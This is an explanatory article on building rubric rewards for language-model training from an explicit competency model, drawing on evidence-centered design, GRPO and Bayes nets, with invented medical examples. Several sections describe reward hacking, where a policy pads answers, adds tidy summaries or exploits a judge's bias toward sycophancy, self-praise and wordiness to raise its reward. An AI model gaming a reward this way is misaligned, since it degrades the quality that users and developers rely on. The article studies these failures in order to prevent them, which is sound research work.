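# Designing reward rubrics from an explicit model of the intended competence

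## Rubrics as rewards, and how a reward can be misspecified

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to train language models. A second model, the judge, checks each answer against the list, and the criteria it finds satisfied add up to a reward. Evidence-centered design (ECD) is a method for building educational tests. Test designers who use it state the competence they want to measure, decide what would count as evidence of it, and then write tasks meant to elicit that evidence. Rubrics for language models are usually written directly for each question, often by another language model, without stating the competence the criteria are meant to measure. Rewards built this way can go wrong in ways that test designers have studied for decades.

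### How a reward changes a model

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to make it a useful and safe assistant, a stage called post-training. One long-established method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the idea to work in economics, philosophy and optimal control.

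The model in training goes by the name of the policy. Experiments with rubrics commonly train it with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, often eight or sixteen, and each response receives a score. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write the result, the "advantage" of response *i*, as

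$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the response's reward and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. An update then makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a limit on how far one step can move the policy. The reward therefore works only by comparison. A poor answer gains ground if the others in its group are worse, and anything that adds the same amount to every response's reward drops out.

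In mathematics and programming, a short program can compute the score by comparing the final answer with a known one or running a set of tests. Nobody can write such a program for medical advice or for an explanation of a research field. Reward models trained on human preferences can score these answers, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models overfit to length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases, and that they need large numbers of comparisons. Asking a judge for a single mark out of ten is simpler, but the mark doesn't show why the judge gave it.

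Rubrics offered a middle way. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), traces the concept to educational measurement. It describes the finest-grained rubrics as "atomic", meaning that each criterion is a minimal yes-or-no proposition, so the judge decides only whether a response has a property, not to what degree. By August 2026, Yang and colleagues were calling rubric-based reinforcement learning a standard way to post-train models on tasks without verifiable answers.

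### The weighted sum

The usual reward is the weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the weight of all the criteria:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x, y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, $w_j$ the weight of criterion *j*, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic correctness check is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

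Faults need slightly different handling, and there are two equivalent conventions for scoring them. Gunjal and colleagues word the criteria positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the points by avoiding the fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives criteria that describe faults negative weights and credits the weight's absolute value when the fault is absent.

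One of the sample questions that Gunjal and colleagues publish is how much sodium bicarbonate to give, in the first four hours, to a 50-year-old man of 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first because rapid overcorrection is itself risky. The published rubric has seven criteria, and three are enough to show the arithmetic: the response applies the formula (weight 5), recommends about 150 mEq (weight 5), and explains why the first correction should be partial (weight 4). Suppose the policy writes four responses.

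| Response | Formula (5) | Dose of 150 mEq (5) | Reason for partial correction (4) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 14/14 = 1.00 | +1.49 |
| B | met | not met | met | 9/14 = 0.64 | −0.08 |
| C | not met | met | met | 9/14 = 0.64 | −0.08 |
| D | met | not met | not met | 5/14 = 0.36 | −1.33 |

Training will rightly favour A and move away from D. But B and C receive the same reward, even though C gives the safe dose and B does not, a difference that matters a good deal in patient care. They would still tie on the coarser scale that Gunjal and colleagues used in training (1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones), because the formula and the dose both count as essential. D is worse than its score suggests, because it works out 780 mEq and stops, leaving the reader with a figure more than five times the recommended dose. If the other three responses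 had met no criteria, D would have had the highest advantage in the group, and the update would have made answers like it more likely.

### Constructs, validity and two ways to miss

A reward is misspecified when what it scores differs from what its designers want. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, has terms for the same problem in tests. The construct is what a test's designers want to know about. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines a construct as an abstract concept that nobody can measure directly. "Mathematical reasoning" and "gives safe medical advice" are both constructs. A tester has to define a construct in workable terms and then observe proxies for it.

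Validity is the extent to which an evaluation measures the construct it is meant to measure. Truong and Koyejo, in *AI Measurement Science*, model the construct as a hidden variable that causes the responses to the test items. They note that quite different hidden structures can produce identical data. A high score on a rubric therefore cannot show that the rubric is valid, however many responses one collects. The case for validity has to combine several kinds of evidence, such as expert review of the content and agreement with outside measures. R Computing Lab's *Unified validity and threats* accordingly treats validity as a matter of degree.

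The psychologist Samuel Messick named two main threats to validity. The first is construct underrepresentation, where a score leaves out part of the construct. Educators Technology's *What Is Assessment Validity* (2026) gives the example of a writing test that covers only grammar and mechanics and so misses argument and organization. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, where something outside the construct affects the score, as when a science test turns into a test of reading.

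Both also apply to rewards. The bicarbonate rubric underrepresents safe medical advice: none of its seven criteria asks for a repeat blood test after the first dose, and none deducts points for a false statement about another drug. A response could meet all seven and still endanger the patient. In an ordinary exam, this gap would limit what examiners learn about the candidate, but in training it can also let the unscored qualities get worse, because no part of the reward preserves them. If a longer answer satisfies more criteria but also contains more errors, the update will favour longer answers despite the errors.

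Yang and colleagues illustrate irrelevant variance with the criterion "well-organized", which recurs across many prompts in rubric datasets. A policy can meet that criterion on every prompt by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the summary contains. The judge's leanings can have a similar effect. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and a bias towards wordiness among the weaknesses that rubric-based training is prone to exploit. Researchers use the term reward hacking for behaviour that raises the reward while moving away from the designers' aim.

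The remedies for the two threats conflict to some extent. Adding criteria can close a gap in coverage, but each new criterion also gives the judge another statement to misread and the policy another surface feature to produce. A longer rubric may well represent the construct better but also contain more irrelevant variance.

### Where the error enters

A rubric reward has three parts: the source of the criteria, the evaluator that scores a response on each criterion, and the rule that turns those scores into feedback. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) represents each part as a separate term in its formal description. Errors can occur in any of the three.

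In Gunjal and colleagues' procedure, a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 weighted rubric items. It is instructed to ground the items in expert knowledge, cover the topic broadly, rank the items by importance, and make each one checkable in isolation. These instructions are sensible, but "broad coverage" is undefined until someone specifies what the rubric should cover. The procedure skips this step and derives the criteria directly from the reference answer, so the rubric will probably omit whatever the reference answer omits.

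The judge can make mistakes even when the criteria are sound. Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by having candidate judges and a panel of three stronger models grade the same responses to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical verdicts and 75.8% of science verdicts. It gave undue credit more often than it withheld due credit. In science, 19.8% of its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected, while 4.4% withheld credit that the panel gave. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, reached 92% agreement in both fields. The panel can also be wrong, though its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

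Researchers disagree about how much such errors harm training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that post-training tolerates a fair amount of wrong reward, but concedes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge. The harm probably depends largely on the kind of error. Random errors partly average out over many responses, but if the judge consistently overscores one recognizable style, the policy can learn that style.

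Responses B and C in the table show that combining verdicts can add error even when the verdicts are correct and the criteria are reasonable. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, identify this as a general weakness of sums, because different patterns of verdicts can yield the same total, and GRPO then cannot distinguish the responses. They also separate two things a weight might express: how much a criterion ought to count, and how much its verdict helps to identify which of the current responses is better. "Does not recommend a lethal dose" ought to count for a great deal, but if every response in the group meets it, it adds the same amount to each reward and does not affect the comparison. A designer may care about both things, but a single fixed weight per criterion cannot represent them.

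Experimenters can tell these sources apart by varying one and holding the others fixed. To isolate the judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compare two sets of verdicts on the same responses and rubrics. To isolate the rubric, they compare strong judges who see it with strong judges who do not. Isolating the combining rule requires turning the same verdicts into a number in two different ways. The sources can overlap. When a criterion asks for two things at once, a judge may accept a response that does only one of them, and the person who wrote the criterion is partly responsible for the error.

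ECD helps with some of these parts more than others. Its competency model and task model address what the criteria should cover and which prompts can elicit it, and its evidence model also specifies how verdicts should count as evidence of the competence. ECD helps much less when a judge misreads plain statements, beyond making those statements plainer.

### One question, three claims

Writing down the intended competence first should make a reward harder to satisfy without having that competence. Designers can spot an omission only by checking the rubric against a list of what it should cover, and they are more likely to question a criterion that rewards tidy formatting if they have to say which part of the competence it is evidence for. A serious problem is that designers may define the competence wrongly, in which case the criteria they derive from it will be consistently wrong too. Stanford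 AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of the textbook by Truong and Koyejo, observes that human testing has had decades to work out constructs such as verbal reasoning, whereas the definition of constructs for AI is unresolved, and that without clear definitions "validity analysis has no target".

The question also combines three claims that need different evidence. One is that the criteria are better, meaning that rubrics derived from a stated competence cover more of it and reward less that is outside it. Experts can check this without training a model, either by comparing the rubric with the competence or by writing responses that plainly lack the competence and seeing whether they pass.

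The statistical claim is that, given the same verdicts on the criteria, an explicit model of how the criteria relate to the competence estimates a response's quality more accurately than a weighted sum does. Testing this requires a fixed set of responses and an independent measure of their quality, such as ratings by experts who have not seen the rubric.

The claim of better behaviour under optimization is that a policy trained on the reward ends up with more of the competence. Evidence for the other two claims does not settle it, because training changes the responses. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the same book, distinguishes ordinary threats to validity, which are systematic but unintentional, from strategic manipulation, in which the process generating the data adapts to the measurement. A policy can adapt in this way without intending to. Before training on the reward,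 good organization may accompany good content in a model's responses and be fair evidence of it, but after several hundred updates that reward organization directly, responses can be well organized without having good content. Only training runs can test the claim about optimization, and they need an evaluation independent of the training judge and preferably of the rubric too. They also need a comparison that isolates the effect of the competency model, since a rubric derived from one may do better only because it is longer or had a stronger author.

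## How evidence-centered design works

Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed evidence-centered design in the late 1990s at Educational Testing Service, the American organization that runs the Graduate Record Examination. They built on the psychologist Samuel Messick's argument that the construct, the knowledge or skill a test is meant to measure, should guide both the choice of tasks and the scoring. On Messick's view, writing the questions is the last step in designing a test.

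Mislevy, Steinberg and Almond (2003) explain in *On the structure of educational assessments* that familiar forms of testing did not serve some newer purposes and technologies well. In *Leverage Points for Improving Educational Assessment*, Mislevy, Steinberg and colleagues (2003) describe a newer kind of test, a simulation that assesses how dental hygienists solve problems with patients. Unlike a multiple-choice test, the simulation has no answer key, so its designers had to work out what good performance looks like and what each action reveals about the hygienist. People who write rubrics for language models' answers to open-ended questions face much the same problem.

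Mislevy and Riconscente's *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design* (2005) traces ECD to three main sources: expert systems, software design and legal argument. ECD took ways of building probability models from expert systems, and the design pattern, a reusable outline for a recurring problem, from software engineering. The legal contribution matters most for rubrics. In Mislevy and Riconscente's example, a witness saw the defendant driving a red car shortly after someone stole one. That supports the charge of theft, but a friend may have lent her a different red car. Lawyers therefore have to establish that a piece of evidence is relevant and credible, and how much force it has, and rubric designers have to do the same for each criterion.

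The work falls into five layers: domain analysis, domain modeling, the conceptual assessment framework, implementation and delivery. The idea of layers comes partly from architecture, where an owner can rearrange the furniture without touching the foundations. Designers move back and forth between the layers, and a discovery in a late one often sends them back to an early one. An invented case can show what each involves. Suppose a developer wants to train a model to advise people who describe symptoms of a possible heart attack. (A real project would need clinicians at every step.)

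### From the subject matter to an argument

Domain analysis is research into the subject before anyone thinks about scoring. For the dental simulation, researchers recorded hygienists at different levels of expertise working through cases. Novices usually noticed a shadow on an X-ray or an irregularity on a chart, but they often failed to form hypotheses that required combining cues from different records. The designers then defined variables to capture the ability to form such hypotheses, which a list of dental facts would have missed.

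For the heart-attack case, the designers would read clinical guidance, collect real users' messages, and compare emergency nurses' replies with those of untrained people. They would learn that the familiar pattern is chest pressure that spreads to the arm or jaw, often with sweating, but that some patients have breathlessness or nausea and little chest pain. They would also see how often people attribute the symptoms to indigestion. A reference answer to one question would contain only a small part of this information.

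Domain modeling turns the research into an argument, still in ordinary prose. ECD borrows the argument's structure from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The claim is the conclusion about the student, and the data are the observations that support it. A warrant is the general reason why data of this kind support a claim of this kind, and backing is the research or experience behind the warrant. An alternative explanation accounts for the data even if the claim is false, and rebuttal evidence supports that explanation.

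*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the parts with a student called Sue, whose essay uses three incidents to show Hamlet's indecisiveness. The claim is that Sue can use specifics to illustrate a description of a character. The warrant is that students who know how to use writing techniques will do so when an assignment calls for them. Its backing is that, over the past three terms, students' essays have matched the understanding they showed in long interviews. But Sue may not have written the essay, and it would be rebuttal evidence if the essay closely resembled a passage in a published study guide.

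Mislevy (2003) points out in *Argument Substance and Argument Structure in Educational Assessment* that the data always include the situation as well as the student's behaviour. "Sue answered correctly" means little until one knows what the question demanded. He also treats construct underrepresentation and construct-irrelevant variance as alternative explanations. Designers can therefore check for both threats by asking, for every criterion, how else a response could meet it.

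Suppose the first draft of the heart-attack rubric contains the criterion "The response mentions calling emergency services". The claim is that the response directs the user safely. The data are the user's message and a response that mentions calling emergency services, and the warrant is that advisers who recognize the danger tell the user to call. But a response may meet this criterion merely by being long, as when a 900-word answer covers antacids, rest, a doctor's appointment and an ambulance. Rebuttal evidence would be that the advice to call comes in the sixth paragraph, or that the response recommends trying an antacid first.

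Once the designers have written down this objection, they know what the criterion must exclude and can replace it with two others: "The first instruction is to call emergency services now" and "Nothing in the response makes the call optional or tells the user to wait". Extra length no longer helps a response meet the first criterion, and it makes the second harder to meet. The designers can also use the objection to test the judge, which should fail the 900-word answer and pass a two-sentence answer that tells the user to call immediately.

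The rewording does not rule out another explanation, which is that the model may tell everyone who mentions their chest to call an ambulance. No criterion applied to a real emergency can detect this, because blanket advice and good judgement produce the same response. The designers therefore need to change the tasks as well as the criteria, for example by adding a prompt from a healthy 20-year-old whose chest muscles are tender to the touch the day after heavy bench presses and who has no other symptoms.

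The exercise can also remove a criterion altogether, such as "The response expresses concern for the user", which a model can satisfy with a stock opening sentence. *Psychometric Principles* compares this kind of forethought with standard procedures for collecting biological material at crime scenes, which prevent contamination and later disputes about it.

Designers can record the argument in a design pattern, a form with a slot for each part. Mislevy and Haertel match these slots to the parts of Toulmin's scheme in *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing*. One slot holds the skills designers want to assess, and another holds any additional skills a task might require. In the heart-attack case, knowing the emergency number in the user's country is an additional skill. Designers can measure such a skill, avoid requiring it, or supply the missing knowledge, as an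 examiner does by handing out a formula sheet. Here the simplest option is to give full credit for "your local emergency number" without the digits.

### The competency model

The conceptual assessment framework turns the prose argument into specifications. Its first part is the competency model, which lists the skills that designers want to infer and the relations among them. Early ECD papers call it the student model. The model may contain one variable or many, and designers express what they know about a student as probabilities over the variables' possible values.

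Shute's *The Essence of ECD* explains the structure using tennis. Overall skill depends on stroke, serve and footwork, and stroke depends on forehand and backhand. Footwork has the largest influence because a good stroke requires it. In this example, a player with a strong stroke and serve but poor footwork has an overall skill level between low and medium.

The heart-attack model might have four skills under the general heading of safe advice:

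- **Recognition:** identifying the features of the message that make a heart attack possible, including when the user has another explanation.
- **Direction:** sending the user to emergency services at once when the symptoms warrant it, and not otherwise.
- **Interim care:** giving safe instructions for the minutes before help arrives, such as not driving to hospital, and suggesting aspirin only with the proper cautions.
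- **Clarity:** writing so that a frightened person can act on the advice.

A flat list of criteria cannot express the dependencies among recognition, direction and interim care. Direction depends on recognition, unless the model gives everyone the same advice. Interim care has little value without direction, because instructions for the minutes before an ambulance arrives don't help much if nobody has called one.

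How finely to divide the competence depends on the purpose. *Leverage Points* notes that one variable may be enough for a pass-or-fail decision, while a coaching system needs a variable for each skill on which it gives feedback. Finer division makes each estimate less accurate, because the same evidence has to support more of them. It also adds little information if the subskills are strongly correlated. Separate subskills are still useful to the designers of a training reward, even though the reward is a single number, because the designers can see which skills have no criteria attached.

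Designers who write a competency model also commit to a view of what competence is. Mislevy and Riconscente compare several views of competence in mathematics. A strict behaviourist would test whether students can carry out procedures for different classes of problem, while an information-processing theorist would look for signs of sound reasoning or common misconceptions. For emergency advice, the behaviourist view is probably adequate, because the user's safety depends on the instructions in the response. A developer who wanted the AI model to reason well about unfamiliar symptoms would need a different competency model and different evidence.

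### The evidence model

The evidence model connects a student's work to the competency model through two parts. Evidence rules specify how to extract the relevant features from the work and turn them into scores. The measurement model specifies how those scores should change beliefs about the student's skills.

An evidence rule can be very simple. The GRE rule in *Leverage Points*, written like a line of program code, marks an item correct if the examinee's answer matches the key and incorrect otherwise. Rubrics are evidence rules for work that has no key. *Psychometric Principles* describes one from a middle school science course in which students play a public health official and write a recommendation on whether to chlorinate the town's drinking water. Scorers give one mark from 0 to 4 for the use of evidence and another for weighing the trade-offs. The sample response misspells "educated"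 and "articles", but neither scale covers spelling, and the course treats communication as a separate skill.

A measurement model links both marks to one of the four variables in that course's competency model. A rubric is therefore only half of an evidence model, and the measurement model is the other half. In AI training, a reward formula that adds up weighted verdicts takes the measurement model's place, often without anyone having chosen it as a theory of how the verdicts relate to quality.

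Mislevy and Riconscente describe a weighted sum as an informal approximation that suffices when all the items contribute relatively independent evidence about the same proficiency. The heart-attack rubric does not meet that condition. A response that advises the user to rest until morning can still earn points for telling them to unlock the front door and to avoid aspirin if they are allergic to it. Two criteria that both reward a list of warning signs are not independent either, because a model that recites the list meets both, and the sum counts the same evidence twice.

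Alternatives to a sum include item response theory and Bayes nets, which represent the skills and the scores as linked uncertain variables. *A Brief Introduction to Evidence-Centered Design* (Mislevy, Almond and Lukas, 2004) gives special attention to this kind of reasoning, in which each performance revises beliefs about variables that can't be observed directly. Unlike a sum, a Bayes net can represent how interim care depends on direction. But its designers have to specify the strength of each connection, and a wrong guess will distort the result just as a wrong weight would. ECD requires designers to have a good reason for the measurement model they choose, which can be a sum.

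### Tasks, and how much evidence is enough

A task model describes a family of situations that can bring out the needed evidence. It specifies which features every task must have, which may vary, and the form in which the assessment captures the student's work. Shute uses the example of the tennis player Rafael Nadal, who won far more often on clay than on grass, to show why tasks should vary. An assessor who watched him only on clay might overestimate his general ability, and one who watched him only on grass would underestimate it.

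In every prompt in the main heart-attack family, a user who has not yet called for help would describe symptoms that could indicate a heart attack. The designers could vary how typical the symptoms are, whether the user blames indigestion, and whether the symptoms are the main subject of the message or mentioned in passing in a question about something else. A second family would describe harmless conditions that resemble a heart attack, to detect a model that gives everyone the same advice.

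The wording of a prompt affects which skill it tests. If the user asks "Am I having a heart attack?", they have already done most of the recognizing, and the response provides evidence mainly about direction and interim care. If the user asks for a good heartburn remedy and mentions an aching jaw and cold sweats, recognition becomes the hard part. A model that misses the danger will reveal little about its interim care, so a set of prompts needs both kinds. Mislevy and Riconscente describe the same trade-off in problem-solving tests: loosely defined problems show how students frame a problem, but students who cannot get started leave little evidence of how they carry out procedures.

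The assembly model determines how many tasks of each kind to use and how accurately to measure each skill. It can be a table of required content or a procedure that chooses each task based on earlier answers. *Enhancing the Design and Delivery of Assessment Systems* (Almond, Steinberg and Mislevy, 2002) describes an adaptive test that can stop once it reaches a preset accuracy.

The number of heart-attack prompts a developer needs depends on how precise the estimate must be and how rare the failures are. If a model gives the right direction on 90% of prompts, a random sample of 25 estimates that rate with a standard error of 6 percentage points, and a sample of 100 reduces the error to 3 points. To be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 1% of these prompts, a developer would need about 300 independent prompts without a single failure. Averages over all medical questions hide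 a shortage of heart-attack prompts, because a dataset of many thousands of questions may contain only a few of them.

### Building and running the assessment

In the implementation layer, designers write the tasks, finish the scoring rules and estimate the numbers in the measurement model. The scorers of the chlorination task had examples of student writing, each with an agreed score and an explanation, and a procedure for training one another. Developers can prepare a judge in a similar way. For each criterion, they could write a plain-looking response that shows the skill and an impressive-looking one that lacks it, then check the judge's verdicts on both before training begins.

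Almond and colleagues divide assessment delivery into four processes: selecting a task, presenting it and capturing the response, identifying evidence in the response, and combining that evidence into a summary. Rubric-based training has a close equivalent of each.

Because presenting a task is separate from scoring it, designers can use the same task for several purposes. In Almond and colleagues' example, students transcribe Chinese characters phonetically. A selection test marks the transcription right or wrong, while a tutoring system classifies the mistake, for instance as a confusion of tones. Similarly, a developer could train a model on heart-attack prompts with one set of criteria and evaluate it with another set that clinicians wrote separately.

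Mislevy and Haertel concede there is a case for the objection that competent test designers did all of this before ECD's vocabulary existed. They reply that specialists can each do their own job efficiently while the connections between the jobs remain implicit, so an improvement in one part can conflict with another in ways nobody foresaw. They expect larger gains for new kinds of test, which have no established procedure to copy. Rewards for open-ended answers are closer to these new tests. An experienced cardiologist might well write a good rubric without drawing a diagram, but a colleague could not tell from the rubric alone which omissions were deliberate.

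The method takes a lot of time and expertise to set up, which Shute names as the main barrier to using it. She also warns that a competency model can be too coarse to give useful evidence or too fine to manage, and that scoring complex work remains somewhat subjective even with strong rubrics. The setup effort is easier to justify for several hundred prompts that share one competency model than for a single question.

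### What carries over to rewards

ECD was made for testing people, and two of its assumptions do not hold in training. An educational test combines a student's work on many tasks into a conclusion about the student, but a reward scores one response to one prompt. The competency model in a reward therefore describes the quality of a single response. The policy's competence can be judged only across many prompts, so a rule for when to stop collecting evidence belongs in the evaluation of the trained model.

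The other assumption is that ability stays fixed during the test. Arieli-Attali, Ward and colleagues (2019) identify this assumption in *The Expanded Evidence-Centered Design (e-ECD) for Learning and Assessment Systems* and note that a learning system is meant to change ability. They add a second set of models that describe how skills change and which kinds of support change them. Training a policy also changes its behaviour, which can weaken a warrant that was sound at the start.

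*Psychometric Principles* says that because a standard test applies one argument to everybody, its designers must also detect the individuals for whom the argument fails. In a classroom these may be a few unusual students. This is harder in training, where an update makes high-scoring responses more probable whether or not the argument holds for them, so the exceptions can multiply. Designers would have to return to their list of alternative explanations during training and check it against the responses that currently earn the most reward.

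The table pairs each part of ECD with its counterpart in training. The last column refers to the common procedure in which a language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes weighted criteria.

| Part of ECD | Counterpart in rubric-based training | In ordinary rubric writing |
|---|---|---|
| Domain analysis | Study of expert practice, typical errors and real user messages | Mostly skipped; the reference answer takes its place |
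| Domain modeling | A reason for each criterion, with other ways a response could meet it | Skipped |
| Competency model | The skills that make a response good, and how they depend on one another | Skipped |
| Evidence rules | The criteria and the judge's instructions | Present |
| Measurement model | The rule that turns verdicts into a reward | Present by default, as a weighted sum |
| Task model | Specifications for families of prompts, including misleading look-alikes | Skipped; the questions already exist |
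| Assembly model | The mix of prompts, the criteria for each skill, and the accuracy required in evaluation | Mostly skipped; instructions may limit the number of criteria |
| Implementation | Writing prompts and criteria, and testing the judge on specimen responses | Partly present; the writing is routine, but the tests are optional |
| Delivery | Drawing prompts, generating responses, judging them and computing rewards | Present, as part of the training software |

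## Turning a competency model into a reward: the theory and a worked example

Whatever the criteria, rubric-based training normally uses a weighted sum of the judge's verdicts as the reward. Designers who have written a competency model can instead use a Bayes net to turn those verdicts into a probability that the response shows the intended competence, and reward the policy with that probability. When there is only one skill to measure, this improves on well-chosen weights less than one might expect. It helps more when a response needs several skills at once. The net's probabilities describe the policy's responses at the time they were estimated, so they may become inaccurate as training changes those responses.

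### How a Bayes net works

A Bayes net is a diagram of uncertain variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and a table of conditional probabilities states how strongly. In a test, the arrows run from hidden skills to observed scores, because the skill helps to produce the work. An examiner has to reason in the opposite direction, from the score back to the skill, and Bayes' theorem makes that possible:

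$$p(z \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{p(x)}$$

Here *z* is the hidden skill and *x* the observed score. The prior, $p(z)$, is the belief about the skill before the observation, and the posterior, $p(z \mid x)$, is the belief after it. Mislevy (1996) stresses in *Evidence and Inference in Educational Assessment* that the likelihood, $p(x \mid z)$, contains all the evidence the observation provides about the skill. If skilled responses meet a criterion twice as often as unskilled ones, then meeting it doubles the odds that a response is skilled, whatever the odds were before.

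Combining several verdicts requires one more assumption, conditional independence. Among skilled responses, meeting one criterion must not change the probability of meeting another, and the same must hold among unskilled responses. The likelihoods then multiply. In *Test Theory Reconceived*, Mislevy (1994) calls conditional independence the key inferential concept in test theory. He quotes the computer scientist Judah Pearl, who argued that people invent variables to obtain it. Doctors who find that certain symptoms occur together, for example, name a syndrome to explain the connection. A competence likewise explains why responses that meet one criterion in a rubric tend to meet the others.

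The following case and its numbers are invented. A user describes symptoms of a possible heart attack, and the hidden skill is giving safe directions. A response counts as skilled if emergency physicians who have not seen the rubric would accept its directions as safe. Half of the policy's responses are skilled, so the prior is 0.5.

| Criterion | Chance that a skilled response meets it | Chance that an unskilled response meets it |
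|---|---|---|
| A: The first instruction is to call emergency services now | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: The response mentions a symptom the user described | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| C: The response sets out its advice in numbered steps | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Suppose a response meets A but neither B nor C. A skilled response would produce this pattern with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036, and an unskilled one with probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.018. Because the prior is even, the posterior probability of skill is 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.018), or 0.67. For a response that meets B and C but not A, the two probabilities are 0.064 and 0.392, and the posterior is 0.14.

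| Criteria met | Equal-weight sum | Probability of skill |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| A and either B or C | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| A only | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| B and C | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| B only or C only | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The equal-weight sum gives the response with only B and C twice the reward of the response with only A. The net gives the response with only A the higher reward, because most unsafe responses also mention a symptom and number their steps.

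### With one skill, the net only changes the weights

The net looks more sophisticated than a sum, but in this case it is one. If the odds of skill are written as a logarithm, each verdict adds a fixed amount. Meeting A instead of missing it adds ln(0.9/0.2) − ln(0.1/0.8) = 3.58. The same calculation for B or C gives 0.54. The whole net therefore reduces to

$$\text{log odds of skill} = -2.89 + 3.58A + 0.54B + 0.54C$$

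where each letter is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. A designer who had given A 20 points and B and C 3 points each would have ranked the responses in the same order. If the log odds serve as the reward in group relative policy optimization, even the advantages come out the same as for a sum with these weights, since the algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread. Using the probability itself keeps the order but changes the distances between responses. Yazdani and colleagues prove a similar result for the logistic form of item response theory, which ranks responses by a sum weighted by each criterion's discrimination.

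The net provides a reason for the weights here. Most designers would have put A first, but few would have guessed that it should have between six and seven times the weight of B, because that figure depends on how often unsafe responses meet each criterion.

The result depends on the criteria being independent, and rubric criteria often aren't. Suppose someone adds a fourth criterion, "The response tells the user to call an ambulance before doing anything else", which is almost a restatement of A. On its own, meeting A multiplies the odds of skill by 4.5 and raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.82. A net that treats the new criterion as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 4.5 again and raises the probability to 0.95, although the criterion adds no new information. This problem is well known in testing. *Bayes Nets in Educational Assessment* (Mislevy, Almond and colleagues, 2013; first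 published in 1999) assumes independence between answers to different tasks but allows for dependence between several scores from the same task. That allowance is needed for a rubric too, because all its criteria score the same response.

### When a response needs several skills

When a good response needs two skills together, a net can compute the probability that the response has both, which no weighted sum of criteria can do. Suppose that safe advice requires both recognizing the danger and directing the user, with two criteria for each skill. For simplicity, assume the skills are independent, each with a prior of 0.5. A response meets each criterion with probability 0.75 if it has the relevant skill and 0.25 if it lacks it. The probability that a response has a skill is then 0.9 if it meets both criteria for that skill, 0.5 if it meets one, and 0.1 if it meets neither.

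One response meets both recognition criteria and neither direction criterion, so the probability that it shows both skills is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another meets one criterion of each kind, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Adding up the criteria gives both responses two points out of four, and averaging the recognition and direction probabilities gives both 0.5.

Changing the weights doesn't help. Call the criteria R1, R2, D1 and D2. One lopsided response meets only R1 and R2 and the other meets only D1 and D2, so their scores add up to the total weight. One balanced response meets only R1 and D1 and the other meets only R2 and D2, so their scores add up to the same total. The balanced responses therefore cannot both outscore both lopsided ones.

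How a rubric should combine skills depends on the subject. Mislevy, Almond and colleagues (2002), in *Modeling conditional probabilities in complex educational assessments*, distinguish conjunctive tables, where success needs every skill, from compensatory ones, where strength in one skill offsets weakness in another, and disjunctive ones, where any one skill is enough. Emergency advice is plausibly conjunctive, since an answer that recognizes a heart attack is little use if it then tells the person to rest. For an essay marked on evidence and style, an average may be reasonable. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), which builds prerequisites into a rubric reward, acknowledges that a mistaken structure can do harm, since a wrong prerequisite can suppress deserved credit and a missing one can leave false credit in place.

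The paper on Bayes nets shows how much more a pattern of answers can reveal than a total score. Mislevy and colleagues modelled how middle-school students subtract mixed numbers, using fifteen problems and five skills. From one student's answers, ten of which were correct, the net raised the probability that the student could do basic fraction subtraction from 0.88 to 0.999 and lowered the probability that the student could simplify fractions from 0.62 to 0.06. A teacher can act on these separate estimates, but a reward has to combine them into one number, so the gain over a total score depends on how they are combined.

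Sometimes a correct answer is evidence of less skill. Mislevy describes experiments by the psychologist Robert Siegler in which children predicted which way a loaded balance beam would tip. Young children who consider only the weights get 97% of one type of problem right, because the heavier side happens to go down. Children who have realized that distance also matters, but don't yet know how to combine it with weight, have to guess, and under the model they have a 33% chance of being right. No sum of item scores with positive weights can represent this. Similarly, a policy that tells everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance will meet criterion A more reliably than a policy that weighs the symptoms.

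### The quality of a response and the ability of a policy

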